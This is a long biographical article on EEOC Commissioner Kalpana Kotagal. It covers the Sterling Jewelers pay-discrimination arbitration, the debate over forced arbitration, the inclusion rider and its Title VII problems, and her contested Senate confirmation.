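# Kalpana Kotagal: from civil rights litigator to EEOC Commissioner

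## Education and class actions at Cohen Milstein

Kalpana Kotagal is an American civil rights lawyer and a member of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination. President Biden nominated her in April 2022, and the Senate confirmed her in July 2023. According to the EEOC (2023), she took the oath that August for a term ending on July 1, 2027. She has been the Commission's only Democrat since January 2025. She previously spent about seventeen years at Cohen Milstein Sellers & Toll, a Washington law firm, where she brought class actions for workers. She also co-wrote the inclusion rider, a clause in film contracts that commits a production to seek diverse candidates for roles and crew jobs.

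The president fills the Commission's five seats, with the Senate's consent, for staggered five-year terms, and no more than three members may come from one party. Most of the agency's cases begin with a charge, a worker's formal complaint against an employer. EEOC staff investigate, and if they find reasonable cause to believe that the employer discriminated, they must first try to negotiate a settlement. If that fails, the agency can sue. If it chooses not to, the worker receives a notice of the right to sue and can go to court with her own lawyer.

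These cases rest mainly on Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans job discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can violate it in two ways. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, as when a manager passes over a woman because of her sex. Disparate impact occurs, even without intent to discriminate, when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group and the needs of the job do not justify it, such as a height requirement for a desk job. Workers can bring either claim as a class action, a lawsuit in which a few named people sue on behalf of many with the same claim. A worker who has lost a thousand dollars a year in pay may have no other way to make a case worth a lawyer's time.

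Kotagal graduated with honors from Stanford and earned her law degree cum laude from the University of Pennsylvania. She then clerked for Judge Betty Binns Fletcher of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and joined Cohen Milstein in 2006, according to her profile at the Women's Media Center. She became a partner in the firm's civil rights and employment group and chaired its Hiring and Diversity Committee. In the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions' *Nomination of Kalpana Kotagal* (2023), Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio recalled asking her why she had chosen to represent workers. He said she answered by talking about her parents, who came from India, worked in health care in Cincinnati and sometimes faced discrimination. At the same hearing, Kotagal said her clients before the EEOC had included veterans with disabilities, pregnant workers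 and survivors of harassment.

### The Sterling Jewelers case

Her best-documented case, against Sterling Jewelers, is also one of the longest. Sterling runs the Kay and Jared chains and had nearly 1,700 stores at the time. In 2005 Dawn Souto-Coons, an assistant manager in Brandon, Florida, found a payroll form showing that most of the women at her store earned less than the men, despite having more experience. One of the women, Marie Wolf, held company-wide sales records. When Wolf complained, her store manager replied that he "has to take care of his boys," according to Impact Fund's *Class Action Breaks Pattern & Practice of Discrimination For 67,000 Women*, which gives the women's side. The first five charges reached the EEOC that year.

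In January 2008 the EEOC found cause to believe that Sterling discriminated against women nationwide in pay and promotion. The agency sued that September and settled in 2017 for a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement under which outsiders would examine the company's pay and promotion policies. The women got no money from it, so any back pay would have to come from their own case.

They could not take that case to a jury. Sterling's employees had signed up to a program called RESOLVE, which sent disputes to arbitration, a private hearing before a decision-maker whom the parties choose. Cohen Milstein's *Jock et al. v. Sterling Jewelers Inc*, the firm's history of the case, dates the filing to March 2008. The women had also sued in federal court, but their own lawyers asked the judge to refer the matter to arbitration, according to *Jock et al v. Sterling Jewelers, Inc*, a 2015 order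 from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. The lawyers probably saw little to gain from fighting arbitration, given what the women had signed. Top Class Actions, a website that tracks settlements, lists Kotagal as class counsel alongside her colleagues Joseph Sellers and Harini Srinivasan and lawyers from several other practices.

A disparate-impact claim has to identify a particular practice, not just show that women at a company earn less. The lawyers picked out three practices at Sterling. The company gave credit for certain kinds of earlier work when it set starting pay, awarded raises as a percentage of current pay, and chose managers from within through a system called Succession Planning, without posting the vacancies.

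Next they had to show a gap and connect it to those practices. Their economist, Louis Lanier, used multiple regression, a method that estimates how much of a difference in pay goes with sex after allowing for other differences between people. In outline, the model looks like this:

pay = b × (1 for a woman, 0 for a man) + effects of job, store, tenure, years spent elsewhere and performance + error

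If men and women who match on everything else earn the same, b should be close to zero. Lanier found instead that women earned between $488 and $1,308 a year less than comparable men, according to *Class Determination Award*, arbitrator Kathleen Roberts's 2015 ruling on whether the case could proceed as a class action. To judge whether chance could produce such a gap, statisticians divide it by its standard error. Courts usually treat a result of about two as significant, since chance alone would produce one that large about one time in twenty. Lanier's results ran from 4.7 to 9.8, and chance alone would produce even the lowest less than once in 300,000 times. The women also had higher performance ratings on average, and those in full-time sales jobs earned more commission than the men did.

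To help explain the pay gap, Kathleen Lundquist, a psychologist who studies hiring and pay systems, had her team sort the experience listed on more than 5,000 job applications. Lanier found that from 2003 to mid-2009, women started on lower pay than men with the same kinds and amounts of experience. After Sterling began calculating starting pay with a computer formula in July 2009, the gap that remained after accounting for experience was too small to be statistically significant. But when Lanier stopped adjusting for management experience, the gap widened in every period. Women had less of that experience, so a formula that rewarded it paid them less. Sterling had never formally studied which kinds of experience the job required. According to Lundquist, the company concluded from its own analysis in 2012 that former managers did not make better sales associates.

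Percentage raises then widened the pay gap in dollar terms. Suppose a woman earned $10.00 an hour and a man earned $10.40, a gap of the size that a Sterling vice president reported internally in 2006. If both received 3 percent raises each year for ten years, the gap would grow from 40 cents to about 54 cents, even if their ratings were always the same.

Sterling's economist, Michael Ward, reached the opposite conclusion in his own analysis. After he accounted for women's shorter experience and lower sales before they joined, men and women had the same starting pay. He also found that each extra dollar of hourly pay the formula recommended was associated with about $32,000 more in annual sales, which suggests that the formula measured something real. For promotions, he counted only employees who had registered an interest in moving up, and among them women did as well as men or better. Lanier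 distrusted the register because more than 40 percent of the promoted employees on it had first signed up less than a month before their promotion, which suggested that managers had already chosen them. Ward replied that if managers were picking favorites, they picked women more often.

So the experts disagreed about which factors the equation should include. Leaving out management experience creates a false pay gap if that experience helps people sell jewelry, but including it hides a real gap if it doesn't. Pay data cannot settle whether it helps, because that depends on what the job requires. Once workers show that a practice caused a gap, the law requires the employer to either rebut their statistics or prove that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. Even then, the workers can win by identifying another practice that would serve the business without the harm.

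Before anyone could decide those questions, the women had to show that they could sue as a class despite *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*, the 2011 decision in which the Supreme Court rejected a class of about 1.5 million women. Wal-Mart had left pay and promotion largely to local managers. The Court reasoned that thousands of managers using their own judgment do not amount to one practice, and that women suing together need some "glue" connecting those decisions. Sterling argued that its case was the same. Roberts partly disagreed. Sterling had companywide rules, and Lanier had measured the gaps at the levels where managers applied them. Among full-time sales associates, for instance, women were at a pay disadvantage in 71 percent of districts.

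On February 2, 2015, Roberts certified a class for the disparate-impact claim. The class could seek a declaration that the practices were unlawful and an order to change them, but not damages. She declined to certify a class for the intentional-discrimination claim. The lawyers had supported that claim with close to 200 statements, many describing groping, vulgar remarks and stereotyping by executives, and with a psychologist's argument that such conduct spreads down the ranks. The statements came from less than half a percent of the 44,000 women in the proposed class, and the psychologist could not say how many pay decisions the culture had affected. Roberts made no finding that Sterling had discriminated, and the company denies that it did.

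The case took another seven years. In 2018 a federal judge limited the class to women who had opted in, an appeals court restored the full class in 2019, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Sterling's appeal in October 2020. The parties settled in June 2022, three months before the trial date. John Gleeson, a former federal judge who had taken over as arbitrator, approved a fund of $175,366,000 in *Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (Gleeson, 2022). He certified the money claims only for the settlement, which allowed it to cover them without overruling Roberts's refusal to certify them.

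The lawyers received $45 million in fees and $4.866 million for their costs. After another $500,000 for administration, $125 million remained for the women. Cohen Milstein (2022) put the class at about 68,000, so the average share was roughly $1,840, though individual shares varied. That equals between one and four years of the pay gap Lanier had estimated. The average is modest for a dispute that began in 2005, but the EEOC had recovered nothing in its own lawsuit. Sterling also agreed to bring its pay and promotion practices into line with federal guidelines on employee selection.

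### The argument over mandatory arbitration

While the case was still pending, Kotagal drew on it in written testimony to a House subcommittee, *Closing the Courthouse Doors* (Kotagal, 2021). She argued against what she calls forced arbitration, in which employers require workers, before any dispute arises, to give up the right to go to court. Many of these agreements also ban joint action, so each worker has to bring her claim alone. Kotagal cited an estimate that more than half of nonunion private-sector employees work under forced arbitration.

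In her view, Congress meant the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 for commercial disputes between merchants, and the Supreme Court has applied it far more broadly. In 1991 the Court applied it to an age discrimination claim, and lower courts extended the rule to Title VII. In 2013, in a dispute between American Express and a restaurant, the Court upheld a ban on joint legal action even though an individual claim would cost more to prove than it could recover. *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018) upheld such bans in employment contracts.

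This mattered to a lawyer with Kotagal's practice. The Sterling case required years of personnel records, thousands of coded applications and a team of experts. One saleswoman underpaid by $1,000 a year cannot pay for that. She may not get the data either, since an arbitrator is more likely to order company-wide records for thousands of claimants than for one.

Kotagal told the subcommittee about a sex-discrimination arbitration that is recognizably Sterling, though she did not name it. In thirteen years it had gone through four rounds of appeals without reaching trial, and it had lost a year while the parties replaced an arbitrator who resigned. Until the arbitrator certified the class, the women had to proceed in confidence and could not see the evidence supporting one another's claims. In another of the firm's cases, workers said a very large company had misclassified them as independent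 contractors. Their agreements banned joint action, so they had filed more than 1,500 separate claims over nearly the same question.

She also cited research that found employees won 21 percent of arbitrations, compared with 33 to 36 percent of cases in federal court and 50 to 60 percent in state court. Those figures may not be comparable, because the cases that reach a decision in court could be stronger. Her better evidence is a study that found employees bring claims in arbitration at only 1 to 3 percent of the rate at which they bring them in court. If that is right, arbitration's main effect is to keep employees from filing claims at all.

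G. Roger King, a lawyer who had long represented employers, took the opposing view at the same hearing. In *Testimony of G. Roger King* (King, 2021), he argued that most workers do better with a quick individual hearing. He said an arbitrator can often decide an individual claim within 180 days of being selected, while class actions take years and the courts already had backlogs. He cited a 2019 study in which employees who won in arbitration received about twice as much as those who won in court. King accepted that secrecy in arbitration needed attention and that agreements obtained by fraud or coercion should not stand. He wanted Congress to require fair procedures, and thought a ban on arbitration agreements made before a dispute would benefit only class action lawyers.

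King's point about speed is stronger than Kotagal allowed. Much of the delay at Sterling came from disputes over whether the agreement permitted a class and whom the class could include, which an individual arbitration would have avoided. Her example therefore counts more against class arbitration than against individual arbitration. The study of awards is weaker support for King because it leaves out everyone who lost or never filed. A fast hearing also does little for a woman in the Sterling employees' position, who might not know that she earns less than a male coworker. King's argument is good for a dispute over a single firing, but Kotagal has the better case when discrimination shows up only in statistics on thousands of people.

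In March 2022 President Biden signed a law that ended forced arbitration of sexual harassment and assault claims, according to a news item on the Cohen Milstein website. The law did not change the rules for ordinary pay and promotion claims. Biden nominated Kotagal to the EEOC within weeks, and Senator Richard Burr later cited her arbitration testimony as a reason to oppose her.

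## The inclusion rider

Outside employment law, Kotagal is better known for the inclusion rider, a contract clause, than for any of her cases. A rider is an addendum to a performer's contract, and stars have long used riders to get particular flowers or sofas in their dressing rooms. An actor, director or writer whom a studio badly wants can use the same bargaining power to ask for an inclusion rider, which changes whom the studio considers for jobs throughout the film.

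Stacy L. Smith, a communication professor at the University of Southern California, first proposed the idea in a 2014 op-ed in The Hollywood Reporter, according to USC Annenberg, her school. She tallies who appears in popular films and who works behind the camera. Women and minorities were scarce even in small parts, which a director can usually cast differently without changing the story or affecting the financing.

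Accounts of the rider's origin differ a little. Cohen Milstein's *Inclusion Riders Explained* (2023) traces it to the fall of 2016 at Pearl Street Films, Matt Damon and Ben Affleck's production company, where Fanshen Cox DiGiovanni worked. Ms. Magazine credits DiGiovanni and Kotagal with writing the first version, partly from Smith's data. According to the team's own pitch sheet, *Why Adopt the Inclusion Rider* (2017), Smith conceived the rider and "crafted" it with Kotagal. Most likely, Smith supplied the idea and the research, and Kotagal worked with DiGiovanni to turn them into a contract. Kotagal had spent months on the wording before the public heard of the rider, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *Meet the Lawyer Working on Inclusion Rider Language*.

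Kotagal told SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, that she had expected the rider to spread mainly through actors' lawyers and agents. But on March 4, 2018, Frances McDormand ended her Oscar acceptance speech with "inclusion rider." Backstage, McDormand said she had learned of it only the week before, and that it let an actor demand "at least 50 percent diversity" in cast and crew. The Bulwark's *The Shadow of Trump and DEI at the Oscars* calls that an oversimplification, and the template contains no such figure. Smith's research group, the Annenberg Inclusion Initiative, did not post the text for general use until about two weeks after the speech, as The Outline's *This is what an inclusion rider looks like* (2018) reported. By then, several lawyers had published opinions on the 50 percent version.

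### What the template requires

*Inclusion Rider Template* (Kotagal, Smith and colleagues, 2018) exempts lead roles. It covers supporting roles and ten kinds of crew job, including cinematographer, costume designer, editor and composer. It lists women, people of color, disabled people and LGBTQ people as under-represented groups.

For every supporting role, the director and casting director must audition at least one woman and one person from another under-represented group. They must also consider, in good faith, casting a woman in a part written for a man. The same minimum applies to interviews for the crew jobs.

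The next clause covers casting. "Wherever possible," the filmmakers are to select qualified people from under-represented groups so that the supporting cast matches the expected population of the film's setting, within a margin that the parties fill in. The target comes from state population figures, and the studio and Smith can adjust it for the story's period or for real events. The crew clause sets no numerical target, but the studio must make "all reasonable efforts" to hire qualified and available people from groups that are under-represented in the job. The crew terms still apply if the story rules out the casting terms, as it might in a film set in a monastery.

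When production ends, the producer reports to Smith how many people auditioned or interviewed for each job, how many belonged to each group, and how many from those groups got work. Candidates can decline to answer. Smith's team then checks whether the film's characters, rather than its actors, match the target. A studio that has failed to comply in good faith pays into a scholarship fund for filmmakers from under-represented backgrounds, and owes no other monetary penalty. The template leaves the amount blank. For the crew terms, it provides a star with a promise and a discussion but requires no payment.

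For example, suppose a film has 20 supporting roles and is set today in a state where half the people are women and 40 percent are people of color. Eight people audition for each role, which makes 160 auditions. At least 20 of those must go to women and another 20 to people from other under-represented groups. The casting target is 10 women and 8 people of color, and a woman of color counts toward both.

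Suppose the finished film has seven women in those roles. If the parties agreed on a margin of ten percentage points, the acceptable range is 8 to 12 and the film misses it. But the template calls the margin a "confidence interval," which has a different meaning in statistics. If someone filled 20 roles at random from a population that is half female, the number of women would fall between 6 and 14 about 96 percent of the time. On that reading, seven women is within the range, and the target hardly constrains anyone. A lawyer would want to settle which meaning applies before signing.

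Kotagal and DiGiovanni, who now goes by Fanshen Cox, rewrote the rider in 2021 with Tasmin Plater, head of human resources at the production company Endeavor Content. Cohen Milstein's *Individual Inclusion Rider Template* (2021) covers all roles and more than 30 crew jobs, including caterer. People from under-represented groups must now make up at least 40 to 50 percent of those who audition, or 64 to 80 of the 160 auditions for the invented film. The template replaces the instruction to match the setting's population with "benchmarks or inclusive hiring targets" that the company and the artist set. A footnote distinguishes these from quotas, and the company and the artist may consider how many qualified candidates exist.

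The new minimum is less demanding than it looks because the under-represented groups now also include people over 40 and religious minorities. The only people outside these groups are straight white men aged 40 or under who have no disability and don't belong to a religious minority. A casting director could meet the minimum with white women alone. The template also calls for a "deliberate effort" to consider women of color but sets no numerical target for this.

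A company that falls short, on screen or off, now owes a "meaningful monetary commitment," whether or not it acted in good faith. The suggested amount is, for example, up to 1 percent of the budget, capped at $100,000, so a company making a $50 million film would owe at most 0.2 percent. A companion document, *Company Inclusion Rider Policy Template* (2021), extends the approach to every open job at a studio.

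### Adoption and effect

Within weeks of the Oscars, Brie Larson, Michael B. Jordan, Paul Feig, Damon and Affleck had committed to inclusion riders, and Ari Emanuel, co-head of the talent agency WME, had urged its agents and clients to use them, according to Women and Hollywood. AMC Studios and about a dozen smaller companies had signed up by the 2021 relaunch, SHOOTonline reported. The Grammys adopted a version for their 2022 ceremony. Kotagal told Fortune (2021) that this version would include hiring targets and analysis of applicant data.

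These were mostly pledges, and few people seem to have followed through. Variety's *Hollywood Ditches DEI to Avoid Donald Trump's Wrath*, from early 2025, concluded that the rider "never drew much buy-in" and that only a handful of artists had invoked it.

It is unknown whether the rider changed hiring on the productions that used it. Under the template, the data goes to Smith, who may use it in research, but nobody appears to have published a comparison of productions with the rider and similar ones without it. Industry-wide counts are a poor substitute. *DEI is DOA*, by Smith's group at USC Annenberg, found that women and girls had 33.6 percent of speaking parts in the top 100 films of 2024, against 29.9 percent in 2007, not a significant change. Asian characters rose from 3.4 to 13.5 percent over the same years. So few productions used the rider that it could have worked well on all of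 them without changing the figure for women and girls, and it can't explain the rise in Asian characters.

The studios have since retreated from diversity programs. After President Trump ordered action against private programs in January 2025, Paramount dropped its staffing goals for race and sex, and Disney stopped using a diversity standard to set executive pay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Trump's second term, Hollywood sweeps DEI efforts under the rug* (2025). People of color had 36 percent of the leads in streaming films in 2025, down from 51 percent a year earlier, according to a UCLA report covered by The Washington Times (2026). The Annenberg Inclusion Initiative's *Action & Advocacy* web page still offered the rider template as a "living document" in 2026, but there is little sign that new productions are adopting it.

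### The dispute over Title VII

Title VII protects white men as fully as anyone else, and the rider's drafters knew this could be a problem. Their 2017 pitch sheet offered studios training "to avoid potential concerns of reverse discrimination."

The ACLU of Southern California's *Inclusion Targets* (2018) gave the fullest defense of the rider. According to the ACLU, the rider's firm numbers apply only to the pool of candidates, much like the National Football League's rule that teams must interview at least one person of color for a head coaching job. The hiring terms are less strict, and everyone hired must be qualified. A casting director who sees one more woman can still choose the best actor. The ACLU also relied on two Supreme Court decisions. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Court allowed a manufacturer to reserve half the places in a training program for Black workers,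 and in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), it allowed a county agency to count a woman's sex in her favor for a job in a field where men held the jobs. Finally, the ACLU relied on EEOC guidelines on affirmative action, which the Commission repealed in 2026. As a commissioner, Kotagal still counted the rider among lawful diversity practices, according to the ABA Journal's *Star Power* (2024).

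Critics answered that a numerical demand leads employers to choose by race or sex. *Oscar's Curious Legal Advice* (2018), a post on the lawyer's blog Simple Justice, argued that such a quota is no different from a star insisting on white male actors, which would plainly violate Title VII. The employment law firm Proskauer (2018) warned that quotas for the crew could break the law. Cal Peculiarities (2018), a law blog, pointed to *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the 2009 decision that an employer may not discriminate on purpose to avoid a disparate-impact claim unless it has strong evidence that it would lose one. All three were responding to the Oscars, before the template was public. A critic at Cultural Daily who read the template objected that its population target divides up roles.

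The critics are right about that clause. An instruction to select people so that the cast matches a population governs whom to hire. If the invented film has two roles left to fill and is two women short, the casting director has a reason to prefer a woman because of her sex. Requiring her to be qualified doesn't remove that reason, since the man she is up against may be qualified too. The crew clause has a milder form of the same problem. Kotagal's own summary in 2021, as quoted by SHOOTonline, was that those in charge "will seek to hire qualified cast and crew" from under-represented groups, which goes beyond widening the pool of candidates.

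The defense depends on *Weber* and *Johnson*, and the 2018 rider fits them poorly. By the ACLU's own checklist, a lawful program responds to a gross imbalance between a group's share of a job and its share of the relevant labor pool. The 2018 rider bases its casting target on the population of the place where the story is set, which may have little relation to the pool of available actors. It also doesn't require anyone to examine the studio's record first. The 2021 version is easier to defend because its benchmarks can reflect the pool of qualified candidates.

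Casting also has protections that crew hiring lacks. Title VII lets an employer hire by sex, religion or national origin where the job requires it, as when a director needs a woman to play a queen. The exception does not cover race, but a filmmaker choosing actors can claim artistic freedom under the First Amendment. A producer hiring a sound editor would struggle to make either argument.

The EEOC's later position is harder on the rider than most of the rider's early critics were. On March 19, 2025, the agency issued two documents on diversity programs, one of them jointly with the Justice Department. Both are technical assistance, which applies existing policy and does not bind courts. The employment lawyer Jim Paretti explained that the agency's head can issue technical assistance alone, while guidance needs a majority vote of the Commission. Kotagal was one of only two sitting members,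 but the documents did not need her vote.

The joint document, the EEOC's *What To Do If You Experience Discrimination Related to DEI at Work*, warns against quotas and against "balancing" a workforce by race or sex. It lists selection for interviews and "placement on candidate slates" among the decisions that employers may not base on those traits. In the longer document, most of which FEDweek reprinted, the EEOC maintains that a decision is unlawful even if race or sex was only one factor, that an interest in diversity is no excuse, and that a client's preference is no defense to race discrimination. A studio could therefore hardly justify such a decision by citing its star's demands.

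This reading covers the audition minimum, the part that the ACLU thought safest. But a worker still has to show "some harm," and that depends on how the casting director meets the minimum. If she adds a ninth audition for a woman, the eight people already on the list lose very little. If she has time for only eight and drops a man to make room, he has a claim. The 2021 minimum makes dropping people more tempting, because if two people on a list of eight are from under-represented groups, she would have to add two more to reach 40 percent and four more to reach half.

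Other parts of the 2021 version are easier to defend legally. It requires a plan for inviting more people to apply through unions and outside organizations, which excludes nobody. It also keeps candidates' demographic answers separate from their applications, as the EEOC has long suggested, according to CAPLAW's *New EEOC Technical Assistance on DEI in the Workplace* (2025). A cautious studio could keep those terms and delete the percentages. The rider would then be lawful, but the studio could satisfy it without changing whom it hires.

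## Nomination and Senate confirmation, 2022–2023

President Biden announced Kotagal's nomination on April 1, 2022, to replace Janet Dhillon, a Republican and former chair of the Commission whose term would end that July. Biden had already made Charlotte Burrows, a Democrat, the chair, but Republicans still held three of the five seats. Replacing Dhillon with Kotagal would give Democrats a 3–2 majority for the first time in his presidency.

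Commissioners may stay on for some months after their terms end if the Senate has not confirmed a successor, and Dhillon stayed until late 2022. Her departure, before the Senate had acted on Kotagal's nomination, left two members from each party. Burrows then needed at least one Republican vote to adopt any new policy, according to JD Supra's *President Biden Nominated Burrows for 3rd U.S. EEOC Commissioner Term* (2023). Burrows's term was also about to end. If the Senate had confirmed neither her nor Kotagal by the end of 2023, Republicans would have had a 2–1 majority.

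### The hearing

The Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), which reviews EEOC nominees, questioned Kotagal for about an hour on May 10, 2022. Patty Murray of Washington, the Democratic chair, asked how closing the gender wage gap would help workers. Kotagal answered that the gap persists partly because workers often don't know what their colleagues earn, according to the committee's transcript. The women at Sterling had been in that position. She said the gap does the most harm to women of color and low-wage workers. She saw the EEOC's job as enforcing Title VII and the Equal Pay Act, the 1963 law requiring equal pay for men and women who do equal work. When Tim Kaine of Virginia asked about low-wage industries, she suggested finding out where those workers are concentrated and considering more enforcement there.

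Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada, a former computer programmer, said women in science and technology often complain that employers promote men on their potential but women only on what they have already done. Kotagal blamed stereotyping. She wanted employers to identify the skills a job requires and base advancement on them. Her side had made a similar argument about how Sterling credited management experience.

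Kotagal described clients who had lost their jobs over pregnancy-related absences and who said their employers had done more to accommodate other workers. Bob Casey of Pennsylvania was then sponsoring a bipartisan bill to give pregnant workers a right to reasonable accommodation (changes to a job or schedule that let someone keep working). Disabled workers already had that right. Kotagal did not discuss the bill, but said workers should not have to choose between their jobs and their families.

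Most of the questions on disability concerned long COVID. Kotagal said the EEOC should give employers clear guidance as doctors learned more about the condition, and should attend to the pandemic's effects on mental health. She agreed with Kaine that remote work had widened the range of accommodations an employer could reasonably make, and mentioned that she had argued class certification hearings from home. Casey asked whether the law should let employers pay disabled people less than the minimum wage, as about 1,000 employers could at the time. She called it "deeply problematic" for disabled workers to earn less than their coworkers, but noted that the issue belonged mainly to the Labor Department.

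Mike Braun of Indiana, a business owner sitting in for Richard Burr, the committee's senior Republican, was the only Republican to ask questions. He asked whether the EEOC would treat small firms the same as large corporations. Kotagal said that workers need consistent protection everywhere but that the agency might consider "different tools" for different employers. She gave John Hickenlooper of Colorado a more specific answer, saying that small businesses often have no lawyers or personnel staff, so the EEOC must give them clear guidance on what the law requires. Title VII already exempts businesses with fewer than 15 employees.

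Kotagal was most comfortable answering a question about settlements. Tina Smith of Minnesota brought up an EEOC case against the meatpacker JBS, which had agreed to pay up to $5.5 million to 300 workers over religious and other discrimination. That is about $18,000 each, but Smith thought the total trivial for a company worth more than $16 billion. Kotagal said lawyers should base a settlement on data about the workforce and the harm it suffered. She added that other companies in an industry watch settlement amounts, so a settlement can deter them too.

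Nobody at the hearing asked about AI. Kotagal came closest to the subject when Casey raised age discrimination. She said older workers may fare worse as technology plays a larger part in the economy, but she did not mention hiring software. Like most nominees, she kept her answers general, and they give little idea of how she would vote on a disputed question.

### Objections and support

Braun's main demand was that Kotagal commit to keeping the Commission's votes on proposed lawsuits and continuing to post them online. During the Trump administration, the Commission had begun to require its members to vote on many proposed suits. The alternative was to leave more of these decisions to the general counsel, the agency's chief litigator. Kotagal called transparency "an incredibly important value" and said commissioners have an important role in suits that are expensive or raise new legal questions.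 When Braun pressed her, she said she was willing to learn more.

Burr, who submitted a written statement, complained that she had also refused to commit to these measures in an interview with his staff. He noted in the Senate HELP Committee's *Burr Questions Biden EEOC Nominee's Lack of Impartiality, Commitment to Transparency* that the EEOC had held no public meetings since January 7, 2021. Public meetings were again in dispute at the Commission in 2026.

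Kotagal had good reason not to promise that commissioners would keep voting on lawsuits. Requiring a vote lets the majority party block the general counsel, and she could fairly want to hear from her future colleagues before taking a side. Publishing the votes afterwards is a much smaller commitment, and she could have agreed to it on the spot.

In his opening remarks, Braun also objected to a plan by Burrows to collect pay data from employers, though he did not ask Kotagal about it. He said the data would not account for experience, education or skill, and that nobody had proved it useful. His first objection had merit, since the experts in the Sterling case had disagreed about those same factors. But the EEOC could use rough figures to decide where to look and rely on an investigation for proof.

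Both senators doubted that she would be impartial. Kotagal had served as an adviser to the People's Parity Project, an activist group founded by law students. According to Braun, the group had campaigned against former Trump officials and against law firms that represented the Trump campaign. Burr added that it had named former officials in an open letter and demanded that employers refuse to hire them. Braun asked whether those officials and firms could expect fair treatment from the EEOC. "They absolutely can expect a fair process from me," Kotagal replied. She said her own involvement had been limited to widening access to the legal profession.

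Braun then asked about Kotagal's retweets. She had shared a post by Terri Gerstein, a labor lawyer at Harvard who, by his account, had criticized employers for opposing unions and called a judge who struck down a federal mask mandate unqualified. She had also shared a story that wrongly suggested a Border Patrol agent had whipped migrants. Kotagal said she retweeted things for many reasons and did not necessarily agree with them. She did not answer Braun's question about whether she had ever corrected the Border Patrol story.

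In his statement, Burr objected to Kotagal's testimony against forced arbitration. He also said she had at first failed to disclose her role with the People's Parity Project and had admitted to deleting thousands of tweets. Braun did not raise the disclosure or the tweets at the hearing, so Kotagal did not respond to either charge there.

The retweets and the advisory role are evidence of Kotagal's politics, which nobody doubted. Commissioners are expected to have political views, which is why the law caps each party at three seats. Her views would matter if they led her to treat an employer unfairly, and people who had worked against her were better placed to judge that. Murray entered eleven letters of support in the record, including some from chief executives and from lawyers who had opposed Kotagal in court. Murray said they respected her professionalism and her ability to see all sides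 of an issue. The letters deserve some weight, but supporters chose which ones to submit, and a defense lawyer gains nothing by offending a likely commissioner. Burr's complaint about disclosure is harder to dismiss, because the committee relies on nominees to list their affiliations.

Kotagal's supporters pointed to her experience. Murray cited the $10 million she had won back for thousands of underpaid poultry workers. Kaine, who sat on four committees, said he was not sure he had ever seen a nominee so well suited to a post. In the National Women's Law Center's *Nomination of Kalpana Kotagal Before the Senate HELP Committee*, 123 organizations praised her record of fighting systemic discrimination, which is built into an employer's policies and affects many workers. Her opponents did not dispute that record but worried about how she would use her experience.

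### From a tied vote to confirmation

On May 25, 2022, the committee voted 11–11 on whether to send her nomination to the full Senate. Every Republican voted no, including the moderates Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski and Mitt Romney. At the same meeting, seven Republicans voted for another Biden nominee, Rita Landgraf, for a senior post on aging, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *HELP Committee Votes to Advance EEOC, Education, HHS Nominees*.

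A tie defeats a motion in the Senate, so the committee could not send the nomination on, but it remained pending there. The two parties had planned for such ties in 2021, when the Senate was split 50–50 and they agreed to give each side half the seats on every committee. *The Senate Powersharing Agreement of the 117th Congress (S.Res. 27)* (Rybicki, 2021) explains that the committee's chair reports the tie, and either party's leader can then ask the full Senate to take the nomination away from the committee. The Senate can do so by a simple majority after up to four hours of debate.

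This procedure helped the Democrats because the vice president can break a tie on the Senate floor but has no vote in committee. It also added a floor vote. To confirm Kotagal, they would have had to win a vote to remove her nomination from the committee, a cloture vote to end debate, and the confirmation vote. If all 100 senators voted, one Democrat voting no at any stage would have blocked her unless a Republican voted yes.

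Murray reported the tie the same day, but the Senate did not act on the nomination before that Congress ended. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Presidential Nominations* explains that, under Senate rules, a nomination still pending at that point goes back to the president, who must resubmit it for the Senate to consider it. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2023) lists Kotagal twice on January 3, 2023, once among the lapsed nominations and once among those Biden had just submitted. The Senate eventually confirmed her second nomination, having never rejected the first.

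By then Democrats had gained a seat in the 2022 elections, which gave them a 51–49 Senate majority and a majority on the committee. The committee approved her 11–10 along party lines on March 28, 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Senate Committee Greenlights Kotagal for EEOC Commissioner Post* (2023). She no longer needed the extra floor vote, and Democrats could lose one of their senators and still confirm her. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, still waited more than three months to bring her nomination to the floor. The commentary on JD Supra that June took the delay as a sign that he did not have 50 votes.

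The Senate's cloture vote on Kotagal's nomination on July 12, 2023, was tied 50–50, with Joe Manchin of West Virginia the only Democrat against, according to the Congressional Record's *Cloture Motion* (2023). Vice President Kamala Harris broke the tie, matching the record for the most tie-breaking votes by a vice president.

Manchin gave his reasons to the Daily Signal, then the news outlet of the conservative Heritage Foundation. In O'Neil's *These 49 Senators Voted to Confirm Biden EEOC Pick* (2023), he objected that Kotagal would put a partisan agenda first and had worked with "far-left progressive organizations," including one, which he did not name, that wanted to ban fossil fuels. A group's views on coal have no bearing on job discrimination, though a senator from a coal state would understandably object to them. More broadly, he wanted a less partisan EEOC, much as Burr did.

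Ted Cruz of Texas told the same outlet that he was worried by her "record of support for radical transgender ideology" and expected her to attack religious liberty. In 2021 Kotagal had represented a transgender legal group against the insurer Aetna, which agreed to treat breast augmentation as medically necessary for some transgender women. She herself had raised her work on transition-related health care at the hearing. The Supreme Court had already held in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) that Title VII protects gay and transgender workers, so any commissioner would have to enforce that protection. Cruz's point about religion was more serious. Kotagal had told the committee that Title VII strongly protects workers of faith, but nobody asked her what should happen when an employer's beliefs conflict with the law.

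The Senate confirmed her on July 13 by 49–47, with Manchin again voting no. Three Republicans and one Democrat, John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, missed the vote. If all four had voted as they did the day before, Harris would have had to break another tie.

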